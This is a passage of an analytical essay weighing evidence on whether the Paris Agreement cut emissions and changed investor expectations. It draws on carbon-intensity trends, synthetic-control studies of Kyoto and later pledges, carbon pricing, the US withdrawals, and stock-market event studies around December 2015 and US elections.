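Carbon intensity fell by 3.1% a year after 2015, against an average of 1.1% a year from 1960 to 2015. But Pielke (2024), in *We'll Always Have Paris*, found that it fell by about 2% a year in both the eight years before the agreement and the eight years after. He calculates that cutting emissions by 80% by 2050 would require carbon intensity to fall by 8.1% a year if the world economy grows by 2.5% a year.

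Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. An average that starts in 1960 includes decades when few governments had any climate policy and intensity fell slowly. Just before Paris, intensity was already falling by about 2% a year on Pielke's figures. The statistical model fitted to data up to 2015 forecast a fall of 2.4% a year. About 1.3 points of the two-point acceleration from 1.1% to 3.1% were therefore already in the forecast before the agreement could have had any effect.

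The rest comes mostly from how the two sides measure output. Pielke uses World Bank figures throughout. Jiang and colleagues use the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, up to 2022 and International Monetary Fund figures after that. If emissions grew by 0.6% a year and intensity fell by 2%, output must have grown by about 2.7% a year, not 3.9%. At Pielke's rate, intensity would fall by only 17% over nine years, less than the 20% in the forecast.

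So whether the world beat its earlier trend depends on whose economic data one uses. The comparison is rough because Pielke's period ends a year earlier, he counts only carbon dioxide from energy, and refitting the forecast with World Bank data would change it. But growth of 3.9% a year seems high for a period that includes the pandemic recession, and a single consistent series is safer than two joined together. The apparent surprise in carbon intensity is therefore weak evidence that Paris had an effect.

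Pielke's test uses the pace just before Paris as the pace that would have continued without the agreement, but governments already had climate policies in those years, some of them under earlier agreements. If the easiest savings had run out, even maintaining 2% a year after 2015 might have taken more effort. Eight years is also short enough for a recession or a change in one large country to move the average.

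His results vary by country. Fourteen of the 20 largest emitters reduced their carbon intensity faster after Paris than before. They accounted for 39.2% of world emissions in 2023, and the six that slowed down accounted for 41.4%, so the two groups roughly cancelled out in the global figure. If each country had an even chance of speeding up, 14 or more out of 20 would do so only about 6% of the time. That calculation treats the countries as independent, which they are not, because they all buy solar panels and gas on linked markets.

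The ranking also doesn't seem to match how seriously governments took Paris. The United Arab Emirates improved most, and Saudi Arabia and Iran both improved more than the United States, whose rate hardly changed. Pielke writes that the comparison can't establish what caused the changes in individual countries.

The assessment of China depends heavily on the baseline. China did much better than a forecast based on its trends since 1960, but Pielke found that its decarbonisation slowed sharply compared with the eight years before Paris. Both results can be correct, because China's carbon intensity had been falling unusually fast just before the agreement.

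### Slower growth in emissions, and China's part in it

Defenders of the agreement often point to slower growth in emissions. According to *Ten Years Post-Paris*, an analysis by the British climate think tank ECIU, greenhouse gas emissions grew by 0.32% a year after 2015, compared with 1.70% a year in the decade before. ECIU's post-2015 rate is lower than the 0.6% a year that Jiang and colleagues found, partly because it includes emissions from clearing forests and other changes in land use, which have fallen. Carbon dioxide emissions alone, including those from land use, grew by 0.15% a year.

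The slowdown probably began before Paris. Tandon and Keating reported UNEP's finding that emissions rose by 2.3% in 2024, more than four times the average annual rate in the 2010s, which puts the 2010s average below 0.6%. If emissions had still been growing by 1.7% a year in the first half of the decade, they would have had to fall in the second half to bring the average that low, but ECIU's figures show a small rise. Growth has not stayed low every year since then. After the jump in 2024, emissions flattened in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026).

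China accounts for much of the change, so any explanation of the world's response to Paris has to be largely about China. Its ten-year average emissions growth fell from a peak of more than 8% a year to below 2%, and ECIU puts its share of world carbon dioxide emissions at 21.6%. At that share, a six-percentage-point slowdown takes about 1.3 points off world growth, nearly as much as the difference between 1.70% and 0.32%. This comparison is inexact because the 8% was a peak and the figures for China cover only carbon dioxide.

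If Pielke is right that China's carbon intensity fell more slowly after 2015, climate policy can't have been the main reason the country's emissions growth slowed. Emissions growth is roughly economic growth minus the rate at which carbon intensity falls. If emissions growth drops while intensity is falling more slowly, economic growth must have dropped by even more. China's economy grew extremely fast in the 2000s, and no country sustains that pace indefinitely.

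UNEP gives Chinese policy more credit. Its 2026 report says that a decade of combined climate, energy, environmental and industrial policy slowed the growth of China's emissions, according to *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. This could also be true, because China's carbon intensity might have fallen even more slowly without those policies. Deciding between the two views requires an estimate of what China would have done without them, and neither the global total nor the earlier trend provides one.

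### What country comparisons found for the Kyoto Protocol

Researchers can compare countries that took on a commitment with countries that didn't, instead of projecting old trends forward. The Kyoto Protocol suits this method best because only some countries had binding targets.

The simplest design is difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions in countries with targets fall from 100 to 95, while emissions elsewhere rise from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −5 − 10 = −15. This calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty. If the second group was already adding 10 in each earlier period while the first was flat, 10 of the 15 points come from those earlier trends.

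This is close to what happened with Kyoto. Almer and Winkler (2015) showed in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* that emissions in countries with targets had been fairly stable since before 1997, while emissions elsewhere were already rising. Earlier studies had found that Kyoto cut emissions by 7 to 10%. Almer and Winkler argue that these estimates mostly reflect the different trends, and that the effect disappears once researchers correct for them.

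Their own design, synthetic control, doesn't assume a common trend. For each country with a target, they collected a pool of places without one and looked for a weighted average of the pool that closely matched the country's emissions and economy before it ratified. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. After ratification, the same weighted average serves as the counterfactual:

effect in a given year = the country's actual emissions − the weighted average of emissions in the pool

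To judge whether a gap is large enough to matter, the researchers repeated the analysis for places in the comparison pool, as if those had ratified too. Any gap there is a false alarm. They counted a gap as significant only if it was larger, relative to the method's error in matching earlier emissions, than all 19 false alarms they compared it with.

A study of 15 Western countries, with data up to 2010, compared each country's emissions with averages built from two pools. One pool contained richer countries without Kyoto targets. The other contained American states, which resemble Europe more closely and had no targets because the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada's results are typical. After it ratified the protocol, its emissions stayed within 3% of the average built from other countries and ranged from 5% below to 13% above the average built from American states.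 None of these gaps was significant.

Across all 15 countries, the only significant reduction was in Belgium in 2005. When the researchers used American states as the comparison, several countries emitted significantly more than their counterfactual, including Finland in six years. Kyoto is unlikely to have raised emissions. Many of these increases were in 2009 and 2010, after the financial crisis and while cheap gas was replacing coal in the United States, so American states had probably become a poor comparison for Europe by then. The same problem could have hidden a small reduction. The results were similar when Almer and Winkler used 1997 or 2004 as the starting year, and their method did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions. The later journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

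In *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) used a related method but found that countries that ratified emitted about 7% less than they would have without the protocol. Her method, generalized synthetic control, estimates the effect for all the treated countries together. She identified patterns in untreated countries' emissions over time, measured how strongly each treated country followed them before the treaty, and used this to project what its emissions would have been without the treaty. Pooling the countries should make it easier to detect an effect of a few per cent, which would easily be lost among the false alarms when countries are tested one at a time. But greater sensitivity doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the average emissions of Almer and Winkler's 15 countries were, if anything, slightly above the counterfactual.

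De Silva and Tenreyro reported a much larger effect, with emissions 34% lower in countries that signed Kyoto. They gave more weight to countries that resembled those making the opposite choice in income, population, urbanisation and past emissions. They attribute the size of the effect to steep growth among the countries that did not sign. But Kyoto's targets, taken together, allowed a rise of about 7% from 2005 levels, largely because Russia's target was generous. Targets this loose are unlikely to have cut emissions by a third. The gap probably reflects fast industrial growth in countries that Kyoto did not cover, which is the problem Almer and Winkler identified.

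An estimated effect of this kind can disappear once researchers account for differences between countries. In *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, Samuel Houskeeper also used generalized synthetic control and first estimated that Kyoto had cut emissions by an amount equal to 25% of their 1990 level. When he accounted for income and democracy, which strongly predict which countries accepted a target, the estimate became an increase of about 1% that he could not distinguish from zero.

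Estimates of Kyoto's effect on emissions range from none to a cut of a third. The largest estimates come from the studies that do least to make the two groups comparable. Kyoto may still have cut emissions by a few per cent.

### Comparing countries when nearly all of them joined

The Paris Agreement is harder to study because there are almost no non-members to compare its members with. In de Silva and Tenreyro's sample, 176 of 186 countries had signed it, and the other ten can't show what China, Germany or Brazil would have done without it. The researchers found no effect on emissions, but their data end in 2018, two years after the agreement entered into force, and they say this may be too early to see one.

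The results for the 2009 Copenhagen Accord may be more informative because, as under Paris, countries wrote their own pledges and the targets were formally non-binding. Signatories emitted about 14% less than other countries. Part of this gap arose because non-signatories' emissions kept growing, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in a year-by-year analysis that accounted for past emissions.

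Countries that put a number on their pledge cut emissions by a further 10% or so relative to those that did not. This bears on whether definite targets help, and most of the evidence for the difference comes from Copenhagen, where more than 40% of signatories gave no number. But a government that can calculate a national target probably also has better statistics, more capable ministries and more interest in climate change, which could explain some of the difference. These are also national emissions targets, and a shared temperature limit might work quite differently.

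Houskeeper dealt with the missing control group by comparing countries that made strict pledges with those that made looser ones. He counted a pledge as strict if it was unconditional, limited emissions relative to a past level rather than to economic output or projected emissions, and covered at least six of the seven main greenhouse gases. Forty countries met this standard. China's first pledge counts as loose because it limited carbon intensity and covered only carbon dioxide.

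Houskeeper found almost no difference from 2016 to 2022. One version of the model gave an increase equal to 1.1% of 1990 emissions and the other a decrease of 1.4%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points in both. The second estimate is therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about 8% to an increase of about 5%. A real reduction of 5% could easily have gone undetected, and it would be a respectable result for the first seven years of a treaty without penalties. Houskeeper also notes a small gap that opens in the later years, although it isn't statistically significant.

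As a check, Houskeeper applied the same method to the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used mostly in cooling. Emissions of these gases fell by about 12% of their 1990 level relative to the comparison, a clearly significant effect. He attributes the difference from Paris to enforcement. Kigali members can restrict trade with countries that stay out, whereas the only way to punish a country for breaking its Paris pledge is to emit more, which harms everyone. The check shows that the method can detect an effect of that size, but not that it could detect one half as large. Hydrofluorocarbons are also a small and separate part of the economy that governments can regulate more easily than energy.

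The comparison measures whether countries with strict pledges did better than countries with loose ones, so it misses any effect of Paris common to both groups. Houskeeper also left out China, India and four other large recipients of foreign money for climate projects, because that money could have affected their emissions. This makes the groups more comparable but excludes the countries that accounted for most of the growth in emissions. Strict pledges came mainly from rich democracies that were likely to cut emissions anyway, so his estimate depends on how well the model accounts for that.

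Almer and Winkler wrote of Kyoto that if a treaty raises public awareness everywhere, comparing countries with and without targets will underestimate its effect. Measuring the total effect would require a twin Earth that is identical except for the treaty. This problem was a side issue for Kyoto but is the main one for Paris, because a shared goal is supposed to change what everyone expects. If the goal made solar panels cheaper by encouraging early buyers, for example, every country could buy them at the lower price, whatever it had pledged.

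*Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (Al Mamun, Ehsanullah and colleagues, 2025) studies 106 middle-income countries without a control group. It marks all years from 2015 on as "Paris" years and tests whether emissions were unusual in those years, given each country's income, population and energy use. It finds no significant change, but this is weak evidence for or against an effect of Paris, because the design can't separate the agreement from anything else that happened after 2015, including the pandemic. It also holds energy use constant, so if a government responded to Paris by making factories and buildings more efficient, the resulting cut in emissions would not count.

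### National laws and carbon prices

The evidence is better for national policies, because governments adopted them at different times and many never did. The EU's emissions trading system makes power stations and heavy industry hold a permit for each tonne they emit. *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) uses data on emissions by sector to estimate that the system prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8%, although permits were cheap for much of that time. Nearly all of this reduction came before the Paris Agreement entered into force.

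De Silva and Tenreyro found larger effects. Countries with a national carbon tax emitted about 19% less than others, and those with emissions trading about 27% less. Each additional climate law was associated with a reduction of about 4%, while policies that governments adopted without legislation showed no overall effect. The emissions trading figure is hard to accept because most of the 34 countries with such a scheme in the 2010s belonged to the EU system, for which Bayer and Aklin's estimate is about one-seventh as large. The larger figure probably reflects other differences between Europe and the rest of the world, and the figures for taxes and laws may have the same problem.

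UNEP's 2026 report works backwards from large falls in emissions. Researchers identified 69 such falls in countries or sectors between 2000 and 2020, and 63 of them (91%) came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy, Xinhua reported. Many of these matches could be coincidental, because climate policies are common. De Silva and Tenreyro's database contains 1,666 laws and policies from 2000 to 2019 in around 200 countries, roughly one per country every two and a half years. If governments adopted them at random times, a two-year period would contain at least one slightly more than half the time.

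Policies and large falls in emissions are still linked more strongly than we would expect by chance, at least if UNEP counted policies in a similar way. But there were far more policies than large falls, so most policies did not produce one. It seems likely that some combinations of laws, prices and regulations cut emissions substantially and many others do little.

This evidence is relevant to the effect of Paris only if the agreement led governments to adopt effective policies. Governments passed 394 climate laws in the 2010s, up from 272 in the 2000s, but the increase had begun before Paris. Counts by decade can't show whether it sped up after 2015, and even a jump in new laws in 2016 wouldn't show that Paris caused it. A better test would examine the text of the laws and legislators' reasons for supporting them.

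### The American exits as a test

The United States is the only large emitter to have both joined and left the agreement, so its exits may seem to offer a test of whether membership holds emissions down. If it does, US emissions should rise relative to those of similar countries after an exit.

The US exit from the Paris Agreement in 2020 is nearly useless for testing the agreement's effect on emissions. It lasted about three and a half months, from November 2020 to February 2021, during a pandemic that changed emissions far more than any treaty could have in that time. President Trump had announced the withdrawal in 2017, so the test could start then instead. But American emissions were 10% lower in 2024 than in 2015, although the median forecast had been a 2% rise, and Pielke found almost the same rate of decarbonisation before and after Paris. Jiang and colleagues suggest that measures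 taken in response to Paris explain the better-than-forecast result. Cheap gas and state policies could also explain it, and both continued while the federal government was hostile to the treaty.

The American exit of January 2026 will provide a longer period to study, but the first full year of emissions isn't over yet. The main obstacle to isolating the exit's effect will be that the same administration also reversed domestic climate policies. If American emissions in 2030 are well above a weighted average of other rich countries' emissions, most of the gap could come from lost subsidies and weaker regulations, changes the administration could have made without leaving the agreement. Timing won't help much to separate the effects, because the policy reversals began only a year before the exit took effect, in January 2025, and power stations and cars last for decades.

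If American emissions keep falling after the country leaves the Paris Agreement, that would also be hard to interpret. The treaty might never have mattered, or it might still be affecting emissions. Leaving ends the government's obligations under the agreement, but American companies still sell to member countries, buy equipment whose price depends on demand in those countries, and may continue to plan for a world that is trying to stay below 2°C.

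Model projections can't fill this gap. Jiang and colleagues estimate that warming in 2100 would be about 0.1°C higher if the United States stopped trying to meet its pledge while every other country kept its own and continued at the same pace. They assume that American emissions follow their current trend, so the estimate shows how much the American contribution would matter, not what effect leaving the treaty has.

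The behaviour of other governments may be more informative. If countries cut emissions partly because others do, as Houskeeper's account of climate treaties implies, the departure of the United States, the second-largest emitter, should weaken their efforts, especially in countries that compete closely with American industry. Researchers could compare those countries with others that trade less with the United States, but they would have to separate the effects of the exit from those of American tariffs and energy prices, which affect the same countries. Share prices around American elections are a cleaner test of expectations than emissions are, because investors react within days.

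## Whether investors changed their expectations

Investors who believed the Paris Agreement would lead governments to restrict fossil fuels had reason to buy clean energy shares and sell shares in polluting companies as soon as the talks ended. After allowing for the wider market, clean energy shares rose by 8 to 10% in about a week, while the shares of most polluting companies changed little. But the US Congress agreed that same week to extend tax credits for solar and wind power, and much of the rise came with that news. The part due to the agreement was probably too small to have changed many decisions about what to build.

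### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with climate policy. To isolate the effect of one piece of news, researchers use an event study. They first take a stretch of ordinary trading days before the event, often 100 or 200 of them, and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers: α, the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β, the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. They then predict what the share would have done on the days around the event and subtract the prediction from what it did:

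abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. In an invented example, a solar company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5.

| Day (invented figures) | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.0% | +1.5% | +4.0% | +2.5% |
| 2 | −1.0% | −1.5% | −0.5% | +1.0% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
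| Total | | | | +3.0% |

The prediction is the counterfactual, and it is better than most counterfactuals for Paris because it only has to hold for a few days. The researchers average the result over a group of companies and check whether the average is larger than ordinary daily ups and downs. This check can make the evidence look stronger than it is when the companies are alike, because 20 solar companies that all rise on the same news are closer to one observation than to 20.

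In *Stock Market Reactions to Climate Risk Events*, Schuster and Lueg (2026) reviewed 50 event studies and found that tighter climate policy tends to lower the share prices of carbon-intensive companies and raise those of low-carbon ones. They also think investors often overreact to prominent news. They advise researchers to measure price changes over a short period, because each extra day adds unrelated news that can also move prices. Their review covers only ranked journals, which may be more likely to publish studies that find a clear reaction than studies that don't.

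### What share prices did in December 2015

Kruse, Mohnen and Sato (2020), in *Are financial markets aligned with climate action?*, studied about 5,000 companies listed in the United States. They ranked the companies by the share of their revenue that came from green products, such as renewable power, electric vehicles and energy-saving equipment. Over the six trading days starting on Monday 14 December, the first trading day after the conference, the 63 greenest companies, which earned at least 97% of their revenue from green products, returned about 9% more than predicted. The 249 companies with any green revenue returned 3% more than predicted, a gain of about $45 billion, or 0.2% of the value of the US stock market.

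The share prices of companies with very high emissions for each dollar of revenue did not change significantly. Within this group, the share prices of ten oil and gas producers fell and those of 23 electricity companies rose slightly, both at the edge of statistical significance. All of the electricity companies had some green business, which brought in 7% of their revenue on average. Investors may have thought that a power company could replace coal with wind more easily than an oil company could replace oil with another product.

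Antoniuk and Leirvik (2021), in *Climate change events and stock market returns*, studied exchange-traded funds that each hold shares from one sector. From the last trading day before the deal to the fifth day after the event day, clean energy funds gained 8.4% more than predicted and fossil fuel funds lost 4.3%. Many of the funds hold the same companies, and once the researchers adjusted for this overlap, the fossil fuel loss was no longer statistically significant. The clean energy gain was still clearly significant in one adjusted test but not in another, which found a 16% chance of so large a gain if there were no real effect. The gain also began to shrink after 11 trading days, and Antoniuk and Leirvik suggest that investors had overreacted.

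The economist Samson Mukanjari found larger losses for fossil fuels in his doctoral thesis. Coal shares worldwide returned about 8% less than predicted and natural gas shares 16% less, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate related political events can provide insights for policy makers*. He measured returns over 13 trading days, from the start of the negotiations to two days after the announcement. Mukanjari concluded that climate policy clearly matters to investors but had not caused anything close to the disruption that people feared from stranded assets, meaning mines, wells and power stations that lose their value early because of climate policy.

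An earlier paper by Mukanjari and his colleague Thomas Sterner, *Do Markets Trump Politics?*, found only moderate effects on fossil fuel companies. Resources for the Future, the research institute that published the paper, summarized it in *Tech Trends May Draw More Reaction than Paris Accord, Trump Election* (2018). The summary explains that in a strong reaction, coal companies would have lost much more value than oil or gas companies, because coal emits more per unit of energy. In the thesis, gas companies lost twice as much as coal companies, which suggests that something other than climate policy was lowering the value of gas companies.

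*Do markets Trump politics?* (Mukanjari and Sterner, 2024), the later journal version, reports that the Paris Agreement benefited renewable energy companies and had largely the opposite effect on fossil fuel companies. The strongest reactions were in renewables, according to IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University. The studies therefore agree that clean energy companies benefited and that their reaction was clearer than that of fossil fuel companies.

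### Why a small fall in fossil fuel shares is hard to interpret

The weak reaction of fossil fuel stocks may mean that investors didn't believe governments would carry out the agreement. But investors who did believe governments would do so might also have marked oil and coal companies down only slightly, because most of a company's value comes from its profits over the next couple of decades.

Suppose a company earns the same profit every year and investors discount future profits at 10% a year. Profits more than 20 years away then make up only about 15% of its value (1 ÷ 1.1²⁰ ≈ 0.15). If investors became certain in 2015 that climate policy would halve the company's profits from 2035 onwards, its shares should have fallen by about 7%. An event study with ten oil companies could easily miss a fall of that size, even though it would reflect a large change in beliefs about the 2030s and 2040s.

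The same arithmetic limits the effect the price could have. An investor who cares little about profits after 2035 will also fund a new oil field that recovers its cost by then. A temperature goal for 2100 can affect such a field only if it leads to policies in the next few years.

### The tax credit deal

Kruse and colleagues looked for other news that could have caused the rise in green shares and discussed two events in detail. One was the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rise of 0.25 percentage points on Wednesday 16 December. Investors had widely expected it, and higher borrowing costs would tend to hurt companies that build solar and wind farms, so the rate rise can't easily explain their gains.

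The second event is a much more serious problem. The night before the rate rise, Congress reached a budget deal that extended tax breaks for solar and wind power by five years. Without the extension, the solar credit would have dropped from 30% of a project's cost to 10% at the end of 2016 (pv magazine, *ITC extension talk boosts US solar shares*). Solar shares had already jumped on Tuesday on talk of the extension. On Wednesday, shares of SolarCity, a rooftop installer, rose 34%, which Fortune (2015) reported as the company's largest daily gain ever.

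An index of 20 large solar companies worldwide rose 7.4% on Wednesday, its biggest gain in almost two years, according to BloombergNEF. Analysts credited both the news and a proposed decision in California that would help the solar industry. A fund that tracks solar shares gained 19% over the week, MIT Technology Review reported.

Kruse and colleagues argue that the tax credits don't explain their result, because the greenest companies still gained about 7% when they left out electricity generators. But that still leaves in the companies that make and install solar panels, which were among the biggest winners from the tax deal. They also point out that the solar and wind credits were a small part of the budget package, but the credits were very large relative to the solar companies, whose share prices the study measures.

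The daily figures from Antoniuk and Leirvik help to separate the two events, assuming their event day is also Monday 14 December. Clean energy funds gained 1.5% more than predicted on Monday, 0.9% on Tuesday and 3.1% on Wednesday. Only Monday came before the reported jump on tax credit talk, and its gain isn't distinguishable from zero after adjustment for the overlap between funds. Kruse and colleagues attribute the gradual rise in green shares to investors needing time to absorb a complicated treaty. A tax deal that leaked on the second day and became public on the third would produce the same pattern.

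Paris could have caused some of the later gains indirectly if it had made Congress more willing to extend the credits. But Congress extended them in a deal that also gave the oil industry an end to the 40-year-old ban on exporting American crude. That looks more like ordinary budget bargaining than a response to a temperature goal.

Energy prices cause a similar problem for the fossil fuel results. Oil was getting cheaper in December 2015, after OPEC failed on 4 December to agree on a production limit. Natural gas was also cheap, because the winter had started unusually warm. Both fall within Mukanjari's 13-day window and could explain why gas companies lost more than coal companies. The end of the export ban should have helped American oil producers, so it may have hidden part of any loss from the Paris Agreement.

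### How much of the deal investors had expected

An event study can also make the effect of Paris look too small, because prices respond only to what investors didn't already expect. Kruse and colleagues express this in a formula, where π is the probability that investors gave to the deal beforehand:

change in price = (1 − π) × full effect of the deal

If investors thought a deal was 80% likely and a share rose by 2% when the deal was reached, the full effect of a deal compared with no deal was 10%. The other 8% was already in the price.

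Nobody knows how likely investors thought an agreement was before it was reached. The United States and China had announced emissions pledges together in November 2014, which made an agreement much more likely. But on the last Friday of the talks, Saudi Arabia was still resisting the 1.5°C figure, and India's environment minister warned of a long road ahead. Brazil joined a group of countries that wanted a stronger deal only that afternoon. Kruse and colleagues say the main surprises were that the text included 1.5°C and that every country accepted it.

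Kruse and colleagues also cite heavy trading in stock market futures around 14 December as evidence of surprise. This evidence is weak because these contracts expire in the middle of every December and the Federal Reserve was about to make its most closely watched decision in years.

Correcting for what investors already expected doesn't make the larger estimates credible. If investors gave the deal 80% odds beforehand, Monday's 1.5% gain for clean energy reflects only the remaining 20%, which implies a substantial full effect of 7.5%. But the correction also multiplies the error by five, and Monday's gain was already too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Applying the correction to the whole week would be worse, because it would also multiply the effect of the tax credits by five.

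Investors may have learned more from earlier national decisions. Resources for the Future reports that Mukanjari and Sterner found one event in the period that seemed to clearly affect global energy markets: China's March 2015 decision to reduce its coal use. An event study of December 2015 would miss any influence the coming Paris conference had on that decision, as the late-2015 forecasts do.

### American elections as a comparison

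Elections are useful for testing whether investors changed their expectations because investors are often wrong about who will win. Few of them expected Donald Trump to win in November 2016, and he had promised to leave the Paris Agreement and revive the coal industry. If investors had raised the price of clean energy shares because of Paris, his win gave them reason to lower it again.

| Event | Clean energy shares | Fossil fuel shares |
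| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris, December 2015 | about +9% for the greenest US companies (Kruse and colleagues); +8.4% for funds (Antoniuk and Leirvik) | no clear change; −4.3% for funds, not significant after adjustment; coal −8% and gas −16% over 13 days in Mukanjari's thesis |
| Trump's election, November 2016 | −5.6% for funds | −2.8% for funds; about +11% for US coal in Mukanjari's thesis |
| Biden's election, November 2020 | gains (Mukanjari and Sterner) | largely losses |

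The fund figures for 2016 look large partly because of how Antoniuk and Leirvik calculated them. Broad market funds lost 3.1% on the same measure, so only about 2.5 points of the clean energy loss were specific to the sector. Fossil fuel funds lost about as much as the broad market funds. For Paris, the same comparison lowers the clean energy gain by only 0.7 points.

Coal companies in the United States gained much more than fossil fuel companies in general. The most striking case was the miner Peabody Energy, whose shares rose by 50%. Peabody was under bankruptcy protection, and a bankrupt company's shares can rise or fall sharply because they are worth something only if its debts turn out to be manageable. Mukanjari's results for coal companies in other countries were mixed. If investors had thought that Trump's victory would weaken climate policy everywhere, coal shares outside the United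 States should have risen more consistently.

Coal futures prices fell by up to 27% in the three weeks after the election, relative to what Mukanjari's method predicted, while natural gas futures prices rose by up to 19%. He infers that investors expected Trump to increase the coal supply. They seem to have been thinking more about American mining rules than about how much coal the world would burn under a weaker treaty.

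Climate policy may not explain the loss for clean energy either. Aklin (2018) studied renewable energy shares after the same election and thinks investors were mainly worried that trade barriers would hurt the industry. A president can quickly raise tariffs on imported solar panels, while Aklin thinks other White House decisions have only limited consequences.

Mukanjari and Sterner found that the election of Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin the Paris Agreement, helped renewable energy companies and mostly hurt fossil fuel companies. The reversal fits the view that investors care about climate policy, but Biden had also promised heavy public spending on clean energy. In *2024 US election*, Comincioli and Donadelli (2026) found that after Trump's second victory, in 2024, companies with low ratings for environmental and social conduct generally did better than those with high ratings.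 Their results changed with how they defined a green company, so even the direction of such an effect can depend on that definition.

Mukanjari considers the Paris Agreement and the 2016 US election equally important to energy markets. If he is right, a treaty among nearly 200 governments affected investors about as much as a change of US president. Investors who expected the treaty to constrain governments would have had less reason to care who won the election. Their reaction suggests that they expected each government to decide its own climate policy, with the agreement having at most a modest influence.

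### The fall in green shares in early 2016

A study of Europe seems to contradict the American results. *Propensity score with factor loadings* found that the shares of environmentally committed companies returned about 7 percentage points less in the first quarter of 2016 than they would have without the agreement. The study covers 224 large companies, 29 of which it counts as green.

Like the synthetic control studies of Kyoto, this one doesn't assume that green and ordinary companies would have followed the same trend without the treaty. The researchers used quarterly share prices since 1998 to estimate three hidden influences on all the companies, which might be interest rates or the price of oil, and how sensitive each company was to them. They then gave more weight to ordinary companies whose sensitivities resembled those of the green ones. The estimated loss ranged from about 4 to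 7 points with other methods.

The study counts a company as green if it issued its first green bond, a loan from investors for environmental projects, between 2016 and 2019. In early 2016 investors couldn't know which companies would do this. The researchers reply that such bonds take a long time to prepare and that investors may have seen signs of them earlier. But a company's decision to issue one could depend on what happened to it after Paris, including how its shares performed. The two groups still differed in several respects after weighting, so something other than their environmental plans may explain the gap.

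The event window is also a problem. The first quarter of 2016 begins more than two weeks after the agreement, so any price jump in the second half of December counts as happening before it. A quarter is also long for an event study, because other news can move prices in that time. Share prices around the world fell sharply in January and February 2016 because of worries about China and oil, and shares in European banks, which often issue green bonds, fell particularly far.

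The researchers interpret the loss as good news for green companies because, in their view, investors now accept lower returns in exchange for owning them. Both the size and the timing of the loss make this explanation doubtful. A loss of 7% every quarter would add up to about 25% in a year, and no investor accepts that for the sake of the environment. When investors become keener to own a share, they first push its price up, and the lower returns come slowly afterwards. We would expect a sudden fall if they had become less keen.

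### Borrowing costs and the return on polluting shares

Share prices in a single week can't show whether investors changed how they treat polluting companies over the following years, so researchers look at the return investors demand. A company that seems riskier has to offer more to raise money, either as interest on a loan or as profit on its shares. The extra return on companies with high emissions is called the carbon premium.

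This premium is confusing because it lowers the price of polluting shares when investors first demand it, then raises the return on those shares from then on. Suppose a polluting company pays its owners $5 a year forever. If investors want a 5% return, the shares are worth $100. If Paris makes them nervous and they demand 5.5%, the price drops to about $91, and anyone who buys at that price earns 5.5% a year.

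The best-known work on whether investors changed their expectations is by Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk. According to *Propensity score with factor loadings*, they found that investors demand extra return for exposure to the risks of a move away from fossil fuels, and that this premium became large and highly significant only after Paris. This is among the strongest evidence that the agreement changed expectations, because it covers investors' behaviour over several years and the timing of the change roughly matches the agreement.

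Whether investors demand a higher return from polluting companies is still uncertain, because researchers can observe only the returns investors got, not the returns they demanded. A few years of high returns may only mean that polluting companies did better than expected. If the price of oil rises after a war, oil companies' shares will earn high returns whether or not investors worry about climate policy. A premium of one percentage point a year is also small compared with the 10 or 20 points that a sector's shares can rise or fall in a year. A few years of data after 2015 aren't enough to measure it reliably, and the estimate could easily be positive in one period and negative in another.

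The evidence from December 2015 doesn't fit a sudden premium very well. In the example above, an extra half a percentage point of required return lowers the price by 9%. If investors had started to demand that much more from high-emission companies as soon as governments adopted the agreement, those companies' shares should have fallen clearly. Kruse and colleagues found no significant fall for the group as a whole. The premium could have built up slowly from 2016 on, but then other causes become more plausible, such as national laws, better emissions data or cheaper renewable energy.

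Bonds and loans are easier to interpret, because the interest rate is written into the contract. *Propensity score with factor loadings* cites research by Zerbib in which investors paid slightly more for green bonds than for comparable ordinary ones, and so accepted a lower interest rate. Antoniuk and Leirvik cite a 2018 study by Jung and colleagues, which found that companies aware of their climate risks could borrow more cheaply than companies that didn't disclose their emissions. Both findings show that some lenders care about climate, but neither by itself shows that they started to care because of Paris. A company that reports its emissions carefully is probably well run in other ways too, which may partly explain its cheaper loans.

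Schuster and Lueg cite a 2024 study by Bauer and colleagues in which investors said that share prices don't sufficiently reflect climate risks. If most of the investors whose trades set those prices believe this nine years after the Paris Agreement, any adjustment in prices has probably been partial.

### Whether the repricing could change what gets built

When SolarCity's shares rise, the gain goes to the people who already own them. The company gets more money to build with only if it sells new shares, or if lenders see the higher price and offer better terms.

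The possible effect on construction is small even under generous assumptions. Suppose Paris caused the whole 10% rise in green share prices by leading investors to accept a lower return. If the companies' yearly payouts were worth 5% of their share price before the rise, the rise implies that the required return fell by about 0.45 percentage points. For a solar farm that repays its construction cost over 25 years, a fall in the required return from 7% to 6.55% cuts the yearly cost by about 4%. If the farm raises only a third of its money from shareholders and the interest on its loans stays the same, the saving is a little over 1%.

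The tax credit gives a scale for comparison. The owner of a solar project pays 90% of its cost with a 10% credit and 70% with a 30% credit, a saving of 22%. According to MIT Technology Review, the consultancy GTM Research expected the extension to add 25 gigawatts of solar power in the United States over five years, with $40 billion of new investment. If construction responds in proportion to cost, a saving of 1 to 4% would add roughly 1.5 to 4.5 gigawatts. If Paris caused only Monday's 1.5% gain, the addition would be well below 1 gigawatt.

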